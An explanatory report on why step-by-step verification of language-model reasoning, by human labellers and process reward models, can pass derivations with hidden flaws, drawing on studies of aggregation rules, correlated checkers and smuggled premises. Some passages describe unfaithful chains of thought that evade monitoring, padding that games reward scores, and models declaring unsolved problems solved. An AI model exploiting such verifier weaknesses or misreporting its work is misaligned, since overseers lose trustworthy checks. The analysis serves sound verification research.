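# Why step-by-step checking of a model's reasoning can pass a derivation that contains a hidden flaw

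## What a step-level check is and what it is asked to show

A language model that faces a problem of several steps usually writes the steps out before it gives its answer, in a text called a chain of thought. A chain of thought is a derivation when read as an argument that runs from the stated problem through numbered steps to a conclusion. A step-level check is any procedure, human or automatic, that judges a derivation one step at a time. Developers use such checks to choose among a model's solutions, to train models, and to give people some reason to trust what they read. The checks are attractive because most people who passed algebra can judge one line of a forty-line solution, though few can judge the whole solution at a glance.

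### One derivation, two checkers

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reproduce the screen on which human labellers checked solutions for OpenAI. The problem on it is a school exercise. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5; what is the numerator? Condensed to four lines and carried through to the end, the solution runs:

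1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiplying, 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14.
4. So x = 14.

This derivation is sound because the conclusion follows from the stated problem through steps that are all correct. Now suppose that line 3 had dropped a factor and ended in 6x − 7. Line 4 would then infer x = 7 from a false line. That inference would have local validity, meaning that it looks correct given the steps before it, but the derivation would be unsound. Localisation is the task of finding the first false step, which here would be line 3.

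The human labellers saw the problem, the steps and the correct final answer, but no worked solution. They labelled a step positive if it was correct and moved towards the solution, neutral if it was ambiguous or was correct but made no progress, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. For most of the project, labelling stopped at the first negative step. A labeller would therefore give the sound version four positives, and the altered version two positives and a negative, leaving line 4 unlabelled.

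A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that does the same job with a number in place of a label. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define the score of step i as, in slightly simplified notation,

$r_i = R(p, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}, s_i)$

where p is the problem, s₁ to sᵢ₋₁ are the earlier steps and sᵢ is the step in question. For line 3 the model takes in the problem and lines 1 to 3, and puts out something like 0.97. In the PRM that Lightman and colleagues built, this is an estimate of the probability that the step is correct. An aggregation rule then turns the step scores into one score for the derivation, and theirs multiplies them. With invented scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, the sound derivation gets 0.93. If the altered line 3 scores 0.10 and the other lines keep their scores, the total drops to about 0.10.

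The score that a process reward model (PRM) gives a step is a prediction. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts this kind of learned verifier with a programmatic check, which applies a fixed rule and needs no step labels. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), the labels a PRM learns from mostly come from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations. Some PRMs learn to predict the chance that a step leads to the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct. Liu and colleagues point out that a logically correct step need not raise that chance, so a high score does not mean the same thing in every PRM.

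A developer can use the scores to pick the highest-scoring of many sampled solutions, to filter training data, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. These are all forms of process supervision, which means training or selecting a model by feedback on its individual steps. Outcome supervision uses feedback on the final answer only, and its learned version, the outcome reward model, gives one score to a whole solution.

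Scores can also determine which answers a user sees. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) let a system decline the 30% of questions on which its best solution scored lowest. The error rate on the remaining answers fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. A single passing score matters most in this use, because the user acts on one answer and never sees the ranking.

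### Right, sound, faithful

People often fail to separate three questions about a model's answer: whether the final answer is right, whether the written derivation is sound, and whether the derivation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

A solution can reach the right answer through invalid steps, as in an example that Uesato and colleagues chose as a bad case. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers alone worked out six masks a day, then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave 12. The answer is right, but the second half of the reasoning is not a valid argument for it.

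Faithfulness is harder to define. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the model's decision. Their example is a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a hypotenuse of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. A model may miscalculate the hypotenuse as 16 and then, a few lines later, add 13 to the other two sides without mentioning the correction. It reaches the right perimeter, but the derivation is unsound because it contains a false step, and unfaithful because it omits the computation that corrected the error.

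A derivation can also fail on faithfulness alone. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, and unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut directly from the prompt to the answer. The written steps may be flawless in either case. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a hard diagnosis task. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses that the model could not have reached without written reasoning, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned it. A physician could check every line of such a diagnosis, find no error, and still not learn that the patient's sex had influenced the answer.

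Conversely, a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. The literature is slightly inconsistent about whether a faithful explanation must also be sound. Barez and colleagues list soundness among four desiderata for a faithful explanation, but add that it is not strictly required, because unsound reasoning can be reported accurately. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instructs its automatic judge to keep faithfulness separate from the correctness of the steps. The limited measurements available favour this separation, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between unfaithfulness and the correctness of the answer across the datasets and models it covered.

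From here on, this report discusses soundness. Explaining why a model did something requires faithfulness, which a step-level check does not show. But a sound derivation establishes its conclusion however it was produced. If all four lines of the algebra hold, the numerator is 14, even if the network retrieved the answer from memory and wrote the lines afterwards.

### From word problems to PRM800K

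Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, if there was one. The steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

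The team then tracked two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct answer that contain at least one wrong step, a flaw that checking only the answer would miss. In each row below, the system sampled 96 solutions per problem and chose one.

| How the model learned | How the system chose | Trace error | Final-answer error |
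|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Outcome reward model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 3.5% | 14.1% |

The two training methods led to correct answers about equally often. But training the model to imitate human solutions, a form of feedback on the process, made it far less common for the model to reach a correct answer through wrong reasoning.

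The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet it agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps and with labels based on the final answer on 77%. It had apparently learned to check steps. The researchers suspect that in school arithmetic it is easier to recognise a correct step than to compute the answer internally, and they warn against expecting the same elsewhere. The lowest trace error in the study, 3.4% compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work, came from a model trained against an outcome reward model.

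The trace error rates are also noisy. The 3.5% in the last row, for grade-school arithmetic, is an average over raters. It falls to 0.5% if both raters must agree that a step is wrong and rises to 6.5% if one is enough, a gap larger than the average rate.

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. PRM800K, the dataset OpenAI released with the paper, holds about 800,000 step labels, compared with 9,856 in DeepMind's training set. The labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a considerably harder collection than the one DeepMind used. To qualify, a labeller had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on thirty trial questions. Labellers mostly saw solutions that the current PRM rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because those were the most useful for training it.

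For the main test, a model built on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. The PRM ranked the solutions, and a program graded the final answer of the top-ranked one. That answer was correct for 78.2% of the problems. Ranking by the lowest step score instead of the product of the step scores gave 77.6%, so the choice between them mattered little here. An outcome reward model and a simple majority vote both did worse, and the gap grew with the number of solutions. On about 230 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions for each, the PRM reached 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

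The two reward models in the main test were trained on different data, so the difference in their results may not be due to the type of supervision alone. A smaller experiment addressed this by using the same solutions for both types, and process supervision gave better results at every dataset size. However, the labels in that experiment came from the large process reward model rather than from people.

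The 78.2% measures success at picking right answers. The grader ignored the steps, so a solution like the one about Tyrion would count as a success. The team deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so they used the PRM only to choose among solutions, not to change the model that wrote them.

### The case OpenAI made

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claims a gain in accuracy and a benefit for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. According to the paper, process supervision trains a model to produce "a chain-of-thought that is endorsed by humans", whereas outcome supervision may reward a bad process that happens to reach a good result. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. Here process supervision also performed better, so OpenAI called the tax negative, at least in mathematics.

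Uesato and colleagues had made a related argument. A system rewarded for users' overall satisfaction has an incentive to steer users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people rate each action by itself, later changes in their preferences do not affect that action's reward, so process feedback does not optimise for those changes.

These are reasonable arguments about what earns reward, but the evidence behind them was thin in 2023. Lightman and colleagues trained no solution-writing model against their PRM, so their experiment could not show what sort of reasoning such training produces. Uesato and colleagues did train one, and its trace error was 3.8%, no better than the 3.5% that came from using the PRM to choose among solutions. OpenAI also said that nobody knew how far the results would apply beyond mathematics. The word "endorsed" is also imprecise, because the labellers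 endorsed lines one at a time, up to the first line they disliked. The 2023 work largely assumed that a person who has approved every line has good grounds to approve the argument.

### A better average and a single derivation

A rate of 78.2% on 500 problems means 391 right answers. On the other 109, the solution that the PRM ranked first out of 1,860 had a wrong answer. The PRM did not necessarily pass those solutions, since it has to rank something first even when it gives the whole batch low scores. But Lightman and colleagues also print flawed solutions that their PRM did pass. In one, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution correctly gives 30 possible outcomes. It then gives five ways to exchange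 the same colour, one for each colour, and so a probability of 1/6. That step reads as naturally as the correct ones around it, but Bob's bag holds two balls of the matching colour by then, so there are ten ways and the probability is 1/3.

A developer who wants more right answers can tolerate such cases, because the average still goes up. Someone with a single solution and a row of high scores needs to know whether that solution is sound. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) formalizes this difference by defining two kinds of verifier. A simple verifier learns from random labelled chains of thought and, given enough examples, will probably make few mistakes on others from the same source. A trustable verifier must never accept a faulty chain of thought, while still accepting correct ones on most problems. The paper proves that a trustable verifier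 is learnable if a perfect reasoner supplies the correct examples and the space of possible reasoning steps is finite. PRM800K, by contrast, was labelled by fallible people, and its steps are written in free-form English. The published accuracy of a PRM is therefore only statistical evidence, and it doesn't establish when, if ever, a reader can rule out a flaw in a particular derivation because every step passed.

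## How the reliability of single checks adds up over a long derivation

A reader can rule out a flaw in a derivation whose steps all passed, provided that five conditions hold:

- The opening lines state the problem correctly, and the last line answers the question in it.
- Every inference appears on the page, so each line follows from the problem and the earlier lines without any unstated premise.
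- The checker examines every step.
- The checker has access to everything the step depends on.
- The checker is exact, meaning that it passes a step only if the step follows.

The proof is by induction on the lines. We take the facts given in the problem as true. Suppose that every line before line k is also true. An exact checker that has all of a line's premises passes the line only if it follows from them, so line k, which passed, follows from its premises. Those premises are given facts or earlier lines, so they are true, and line k must be true as well. This holds for every k, so the last line, which is the answer, is true.

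People usually expect an exact checker to flag every bad step and pass every good one, but the argument requires only the first. A checker that sometimes flags a good step wastes the reader's time, but any derivation it passes in full is still sound.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines the same ideal as "hard soundness". Every derived claim must follow with certainty from the claims before it, and the starting claims are taken as given.

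Step-level checking fails only when at least one of the conditions doesn't hold. The written derivation may leave out an inference, the argument may be too long to check in full, or the checker may make mistakes. Even with an exact proof checker, someone may have stated the wrong problem.

The induction also shows why a pass on a late step means little once an earlier step has failed. ARES, the method that You and colleagues propose, therefore judges each claim only against earlier claims that have been judged sound. If an earlier claim is doubtful, ARES includes it among the premises in some random trials and leaves it out of others, then averages the results. The team tested this on synthetic proofs with a rule removed, so that one step used the missing rule and later steps depended on that step. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying judge, ARES scored 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines missed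 errors and false alarms. Judging each claim against all earlier claims, true or false, scored 0.49. On two benchmarks of more natural reasoning the gap was much smaller (0.64 against 0.60, and 0.71 against 0.70), which the researchers attribute to limited error propagation in those benchmarks and incomplete labelling of the propagated errors.

ARES's statistical guarantee is narrower than the paper's title suggests. With 265 trials per step, there is a 90% probability that every estimated score in a ten-step derivation is within 0.1 of its true value. The "true value" is the score the underlying judge would give after unlimited trials. If the judge consistently accepts a bad inference, more trials make the estimate of its score more precise but don't correct the mistake.

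### Spot checks

Suppose a derivation has 1,000 steps and a reader has time to check 50, picked at random. If there is one flaw, the reader has a 5% chance of picking it, and would have to check 950 steps to raise that chance to 95%. If there are 50 flaws, each pick has a 95% chance of missing them. The chance that all 50 picks miss is roughly 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, so the reader has roughly a 92% chance of finding at least one flaw.

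In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on their experiments with debate, a protocol in which two debaters defend opposing answers before a judge. They conclude that, in general, if the debaters cannot find the flaws themselves, checking random steps is enough only when the argument is small enough for those checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They add that with enough resources to check every step, one could skip the debate and run a checker over the whole argument.

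Mathematical derivations are rarely robust in this sense. A historian's conclusion based on fifty separate pieces of evidence can usually survive the loss of one, but a fifty-step proof normally fails if any step is wrong. A spot check that finds no errors therefore gives little reason to trust the proof.

### Rates per step and rates per derivation

Checking every step solves the sampling problem, but the error rates of single steps then compound, as they already do when the model writes the derivation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a probabilistic version of the induction: if each step is correct with probability at least 1 − ε whenever the steps before it are correct, then all n steps are correct with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The probability is exactly (1 − ε)ⁿ when errors are independent and every step has error rate ε. In that case, a model that gets 99% of its steps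 right would complete ten steps without error about 90% of the time, and a hundred steps about 37% of the time.

The checker's false alarms compound in the same way. If it wrongly flags a share f of sound steps, independently of one another, then the share of sound n-step derivations it flags is

$1-(1-f)^n$

If the false alarm rate f is 1% per sound step and errors are independent, a checker will reject about 63% of sound 100-step derivations. To keep that share to 5%, f must fall to about 0.05%, or one false alarm in roughly 2,000 sound steps.

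A developer can reduce false alarms by lowering the score below which the checker flags a step, but more flawed steps then pass. For example, suppose a fairly good checker gives sound steps scores that follow a bell curve, and gives flawed steps scores that follow the same curve moved down by three standard deviations. It misses 25% of flawed steps when the threshold is set for a 1% false-alarm rate per step, and 61% when the threshold is set for a 0.05% rate.

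A 100-step derivation with exactly one flaw passes a full check if the checker misses the flawed step and raises no false alarm on the others. When false alarms are rare, the chance of this is close to the miss rate on the flawed step, however good the checker is on the other 99. Accuracy averaged over steps can hide this, because a checker that passes everything is correct on 99 of the 100 steps. The average miss rate can also mislead, because some flaws are much harder to notice than others. For example, OpenAI's PRM passed the flawed solution about Alice and Bob's bags, and a low miss rate on other errors doesn't help someone relying on that solution.

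### From step scores to one score

A PRM scores each step instead of flagging or passing it, and the rule for aggregating those scores determines how much a single bad step counts. The table compares sound derivations, in which every step scores 0.99, with a derivation in which 99 steps score 0.99 and one flawed step, somewhere before the end, scores 0.4.

| Aggregation rule | 100 steps, one flawed | 100 steps, sound | 300 steps, sound |
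|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Geometric mean | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Last score | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Minimum | 0.400 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Product | 0.148 | 0.366 | 0.049 |

In a derivation of a hundred steps, one low score at the flawed step barely lowers the mean. It lowers the geometric mean, which is the hundredth root of the product, only slightly more. The last score is unaffected unless the checker also scores later steps lower because it doubts the flawed one. The minimum is the low score itself, so it still reflects the flaw.

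The product also drops sharply because of the flaw, but it penalises length. The sound 300-step derivation scores well below the flawed 100-step one, and a ten-step derivation with one step at 0.4 scores 0.365, almost the same as a sound 100-step derivation. Some penalty is reasonable, since a longer derivation has more places to go wrong. If the scores were accurate and independent probabilities, the product would be the probability that every step is correct. But if a PRM never scores a line above 0.99, even when nothing suggests an error, that ceiling alone gives any long derivation a low product.

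A derivation's lowest step score still depends partly on its length. Flagging a derivation when its lowest score falls below a threshold means flagging it when any step's score does, so false alarms become more likely as steps are added. With noisy scores, a sound derivation of 300 steps has three times as many chances of getting a low score by bad luck as one of 100 steps.

Experiments disagree on the best rule for combining step scores, partly because the scores mean different things. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found that the minimum did much better than both kinds of mean for scores of step validity. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the last score beat the minimum and the product. Its PRM was trained on sampled continuations, so its scores predicted eventual success rather than correctness. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward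 Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that successive estimates of the same future success depend on one another, so multiplying them counts the same doubt repeatedly, while the final estimate already takes in the whole solution. Across several PRMs, the last score did better when the training labels came from continuations and worse when they came from people or a language model judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had reported the same difference between PRM800K, which has human labels, and an automatically labelled dataset.

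The last step's score is a particularly poor measure of a whole derivation when the checker tests only local validity. You et al. gave their methods pairs of solutions, one correct and one altered to contain an error, and measured how often each method picked the correct one. A method that judged each claim against all earlier claims picked correctly 79% of the time when the step scores were averaged, but 24% of the time when only the final step's score was used. Guessing would get 50%, so many pairs presumably tied, as expected if the last line follows from the line before it in both solutions. ARES, which discards premises that failed, picked correctly 66% of the time using only the final step's score.

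The mean sometimes performs best even when scores are meant to reflect correctness. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found it slightly better than the minimum but still used the minimum, on the ground that one error invalidates a proof. For PRMs that check reasoning about images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) found the geometric mean best or nearly best of five rules for choosing among eight solutions. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier work in using the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for those that give other numerical scores.

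These results are weaker evidence against the minimum than they seem, because most of the experiments tested how well a rule ranks rival solutions to the same problem. The difference between 0.984 and 0.990 is large enough for ranking, and averaging smooths out noise that could give a good solution a low score under the minimum. But to a user with only one solution, a mean of 0.984 looks like a sign that the solution is correct.

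The mean has another weakness, which Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, prove in two lines. Add m steps that merely restate earlier ones to a derivation of k steps. If the original steps average r̄ and the added steps average r̄′, the mean changes by

$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r'-\bar r)$

so padding raises the score whenever the restatements score above the existing average. A hundred restatements at 0.99 would lift the flawed derivation in the table from 0.984 to 0.987. The minimum would stay at 0.4, and the product would fall to 0.05.

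In tests on 4,687 solutions, about half of them deliberately corrupted, adding restatements raised the score from one open model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, by more than a tenth in 47.6% of cases. The same happened in 22.4% of cases with another, Math-Shepherd, although its average score fell slightly. The researchers added the restatements themselves, so these figures measure a weakness that a model trained to raise the score might or might not learn to exploit.

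### What a pass is worth to the user

Whatever the rule, a user who sees a pass wants to know how likely the derivation is to be sound. Bayes' rule gives the answer from three numbers. Suppose that 70% of a model's derivations are sound, that sound ones pass the check 90% of the time, and that flawed ones pass 40% of the time. Then

$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.7\times0.9}{0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.4}=0.84$

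Out of 1,000 derivations, 630 sound ones and 120 flawed ones pass. A pass should therefore raise the user's confidence that a derivation is sound from 70% to 84%, but about one in six passing derivations still contains a flaw. Of the 250 derivations that fail, 70 are sound.

A pass multiplies the user's starting odds by the ratio of the two pass rates, 0.9 to 0.4, or 2.25. On harder problems, where perhaps 20% of derivations are sound, a pass raises the probability that a derivation is sound to only 36%, so it leaves the most doubt on the problems where people most want help. To go from 70% to 99% after a pass, a user would need a check that passes no more than about 2% of flawed derivations.

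Both pass rates describe whole derivations, so a developer can't get them directly from a PRM's accuracy on single steps. The rates are also specific to a particular source of derivations, and they can change when someone trains a model to score well on the check or picks the model's highest-scoring output.

### Why checking again helps less than it should

Suppose one pass raises the user's probability that the derivation is correct from 70% to 84%. If passes are independent, each multiplies the odds by 2.25, and five raise the probability to 99.3%. At the other extreme, if the checker gives the same verdict every time, the probability stays at 84% after any number of runs.

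Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what happens in between. An answer reaches the user only if k checks all accept it, and for simplicity correct answers always pass. Each error has its own miss rate α, the chance that one check accepts it, and this rate varies from error to error. If a share p of answers is correct to begin with, the probability that an answer is correct after k passes is

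$r_k=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,E[\alpha^k]}$

where E denotes the average over errors. Assuming independence amounts to replacing the average of αᵏ with the kth power of the average α, which is too small whenever errors differ in how easy they are to miss and there is more than one check. In Han's main example half the answers are correct, a single check misses 30% of errors, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3.

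| Checks passed | Probability correct if independent | Probability correct with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

Later checks catch a smaller share of errors because of a selection effect. The first check removes mostly the errors that are easy to notice, so those left for the second are harder to catch. With Han's numbers, the second check misses 51% of the errors that reach it, and the fifth misses 74%. An error is about twenty times as likely to survive all five checks as the independence formula predicts.

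There can also be a limit to how much repeated checks raise confidence. If the checker never catches 10% of errors, a user who starts out 50% confident that a derivation is correct can't get above 91%, however many times the checker runs. This limit is hard to detect in advance. In a simulation with five verdicts per error, Han could barely distinguish errors that always passed from errors that passed 97% of the time, though only errors that always pass impose a limit. The difference became clear with fifty verdicts per error.

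If sound answers sometimes fail a check, adding more checks can make the surviving answers less likely to be correct. In one of Han's examples, the probability that a surviving answer is correct peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty. By then, requiring an answer to pass every check eliminates sound answers faster than it eliminates the errors that nearly always pass.

All of this is theory and simulated data, and the size of the effect depends on how correlated real checkers are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey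 sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2$

By the same formula, even an unlimited panel with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason in writing first made their errors more correlated.

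Kohli's items are not steps of a derivation, and the numbers may not carry over to algebra or to newer models. Many items are also ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them, so "wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of the human labels. But ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain why the panel was worth so few votes, since it was worth only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test with fixed right answers.

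Han recommends spending effort on checkers that fail differently, such as another family of models, another source of evidence or an external tool. Another family may not be enough, because models from different developers in Kohli's panel were nearly as correlated (0.389) as models from the same one (about 0.44). A different kind of evidence looks more promising. In the fraction problem, a reader can test the answer against the question without using the derivation. A numerator of 14 gives a denominator of 35, and 14/35 is 2/5. The altered derivation's answer of 7 gives 7/14, which is 1/2, so it fails this test even if every checker missed the dropped factor in line 3.

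## Flaws that lie between steps that each look correct

A step-level check can judge only the steps on the page. If the wrong inference is one that nobody wrote down, every written step can pass. School algebra has a standard example. To solve √(x + 2) = x, a student writes:

1. √(x + 2) = x.
2. Squaring both sides, x + 2 = x².
3. Rearranging and factoring, (x − 2)(x + 1) = 0.
4. So x = 2 or x = −1.
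5. The solutions are 2 and −1.

Each equation follows from the one before it, and line 5 appears to restate line 4. But −1 is not a solution, because it makes the left side of the original equation √1, which is 1, while the right side is −1.

Lines 1 to 4 prove that any solution must be 2 or −1. Line 5 claims the converse, that both numbers are solutions, which requires the steps to work backwards too. Line 4 leads back to line 3, and line 3 to line 2, but line 2 does not lead back to line 1, because squaring erases the sign. If x + 2 = x², then √(x + 2) could be x or −x. If the student had written the missing step as its own line, "if x + 2 = x², then √(x + 2) = x", a checker could have tried −1 and marked that line false.

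An exact checker would reject line 5 because it does not follow from the earlier lines without the missing link. People and language models are less strict and fill in small gaps as they read. This is usually reasonable, since a proof with every inference written out would be too long to read, but it can let a flawed derivation pass when the link they fill in is false.

### What can go missing

The square-root derivation gains a false solution, but a derivation can also lose a true one by skipping a case. Dividing both sides of x² = 3x by x gives x = 3 but loses the solution x = 0, because dividing by x is valid only when x is not zero. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, a 2026 benchmark of model-written proofs, lists missing edge cases among its logical errors. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well language models grade university-level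 proofs, reports a harder example. The problem involved a family of function spaces and asked for a function that belongs to the space with index p and to no other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never considered the spaces with an index below p, but still declared the problem solved.

Circular arguments use their conclusion, or something equivalent to it, as a premise. This cannot happen if every line relies only on the problem and on earlier lines, so the circular premise is usually a fact brought in from outside. In one QEDBench problem, solvers were meant to derive a result about the distribution of prime numbers without using the prime number theorem. The model o3-deep-research tried to avoid the theorem but then used the fact that the nth prime is approximately n log n, which is equivalent to it. Because this fact is true, a checker that tests only whether each line is true would accept that line.

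A term can also change its meaning between lines. For example, a derivation might conclude that a 10% price rise and a later 10% cut cancel out. If the price started at 100, the rise was 10% of 100 but the cut was 10% of 110, so the final price is 99. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a system of many AI agents that write long mathematical proofs, gives drifting notation and definitions as one reason why individually plausible sections can fail as a proof. A symbol may have one meaning throughout one section and a different meaning throughout the next.

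Sometimes the whole derivation is valid but answers a different question. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes proofs that derive a conclusion other than the one that solves the problem. In an extreme case from QEDBench, the question concerned minimum spanning trees, the networks with the lowest total weight that connect a set of points, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 submitted a proof that an unrelated problem is computationally hard. A person would notice this at once, but a checker that concentrates on whether each line follows from the previous one may not. Some PRMs keep giving high scores when a tester swaps the question.

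A substitute that resembles the original question is much harder to notice. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes a question about a specialised family of polynomials. In some runs, the model replaced this family with a better-known one that has nearly the same name, and solved the problem for that family.

### Smuggled assumptions

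That question comes from First Proof, a set of ten problems that arose in mathematicians' own research. Those mathematicians also reported how the strongest public models had failed on the problems. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee sorted the failures into four types: invented citations, premises assumed without justification, unacknowledged changes to the problem, and local results that the models did not show to be compatible.

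In one example, a model had to smooth a surface with corners. It correctly proved that it could smooth the surface in a neighbourhood of each corner, using a separate change of coordinates each time. But it never checked that these changes agreed where the neighbourhoods overlapped, so its correct local claims didn't prove that it could smooth the surface as a whole.

Premise smuggling means asserting a claim that the argument depends on, without proof or citation, as if it were background knowledge. To study it, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the First Proof questions. One question is, in effect, whether two probability distributions from quantum field theory assign probability zero to the same events. They do not. In one run, the model wrote that the main distribution assigns probability zero to the same events as a simpler, well-understood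 one, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The claim is false in three dimensions, which is the case the question covers, but the rest of the proof follows correctly from it.

The pair found at least one smuggled premise in each of the eight proofs. They also built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument," then asks a language model whether the claim needs support. The tool caught the problem in four proofs. The other four used no such phrase around the smuggled premise. In one of them, the model applied a real theorem to a situation that the theorem does not cover. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) calls this theorem misapplication, which it defines as using a theorem without checking its prerequisites or when they don't hold. The line may quote the theorem perfectly, so a checker has to recall the theorem's conditions and compare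 them with the problem.

Eight proofs by one model are too few to estimate how common smuggling is. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also chose the three questions because models were already known to invent citations or smuggle premises when answering them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also weaker than the models that First Proof tested. The audit does show that checking citations is not enough, because a smuggled premise can appear without a citation.

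### Right numbers from wrong quantities

Flaws like these are hard to count in ordinary prose because experts have to find them by hand. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using iGSM, a synthetic set of school-style word problems. The program that generates each problem records which quantities depend on which, so another program can check every step of a model's derivation.

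In the researchers' running example, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that, and the number of salivary glands in each manatee equals the number of manatees in each marsh. How many organs does the salt marsh have? All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The reference derivation runs:

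1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21.
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 39, which leaves 16.
5. Organs in the marsh: z = A × m = 336, which leaves 14.

The checker tests whether every name is defined before it is used, each step uses exactly the inputs the problem prescribes, the arithmetic is right, and the derivation ends with the requested quantity.

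Now suppose line 4 read m = A + w. The sum would still be 16 and the answer still 14, because A and Q are both 21. But the line would add manatees to ilea, which makes no sense as a count of organs. If the problem gave each manatee 22 salivary glands instead, the right answer would be 12, and the faulty line would still lead to 14. A reader who checks only the sums would pass the line, but the checker rejects it because it compares the quantities as well as their values.

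The team trained small language models from scratch on correct derivations with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems, 4,096 at each length.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with invalid derivations | Invalid derivations that failed only on dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 19 |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 200 |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 384 |

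On the hardest problems, almost a third of the correct answers came with an invalid derivation. Just over half of those derivations passed every test of syntax and arithmetic and failed only when the checker compared them with the dependencies in the problem. Most of the rest strayed too far from the required format for the checker to read. None of the 750 failed because of bad arithmetic.

In 377 of the 384 cases in the bottom right of the table, a step used the wrong inputs. The answer was still correct in 234 of these because the wrong input or the result of the step happened to have the right value, as with the manatees. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are probably much more common here than in ordinary mathematics, since every quantity is one of only 23 numbers and zeros are frequent. The 31.6% is therefore a poor guide to the rate elsewhere.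 The increase from 0.5% is more informative, because it shows that a model whose derivations are reliable on familiar problems can produce unreliable ones when the problems get slightly longer.

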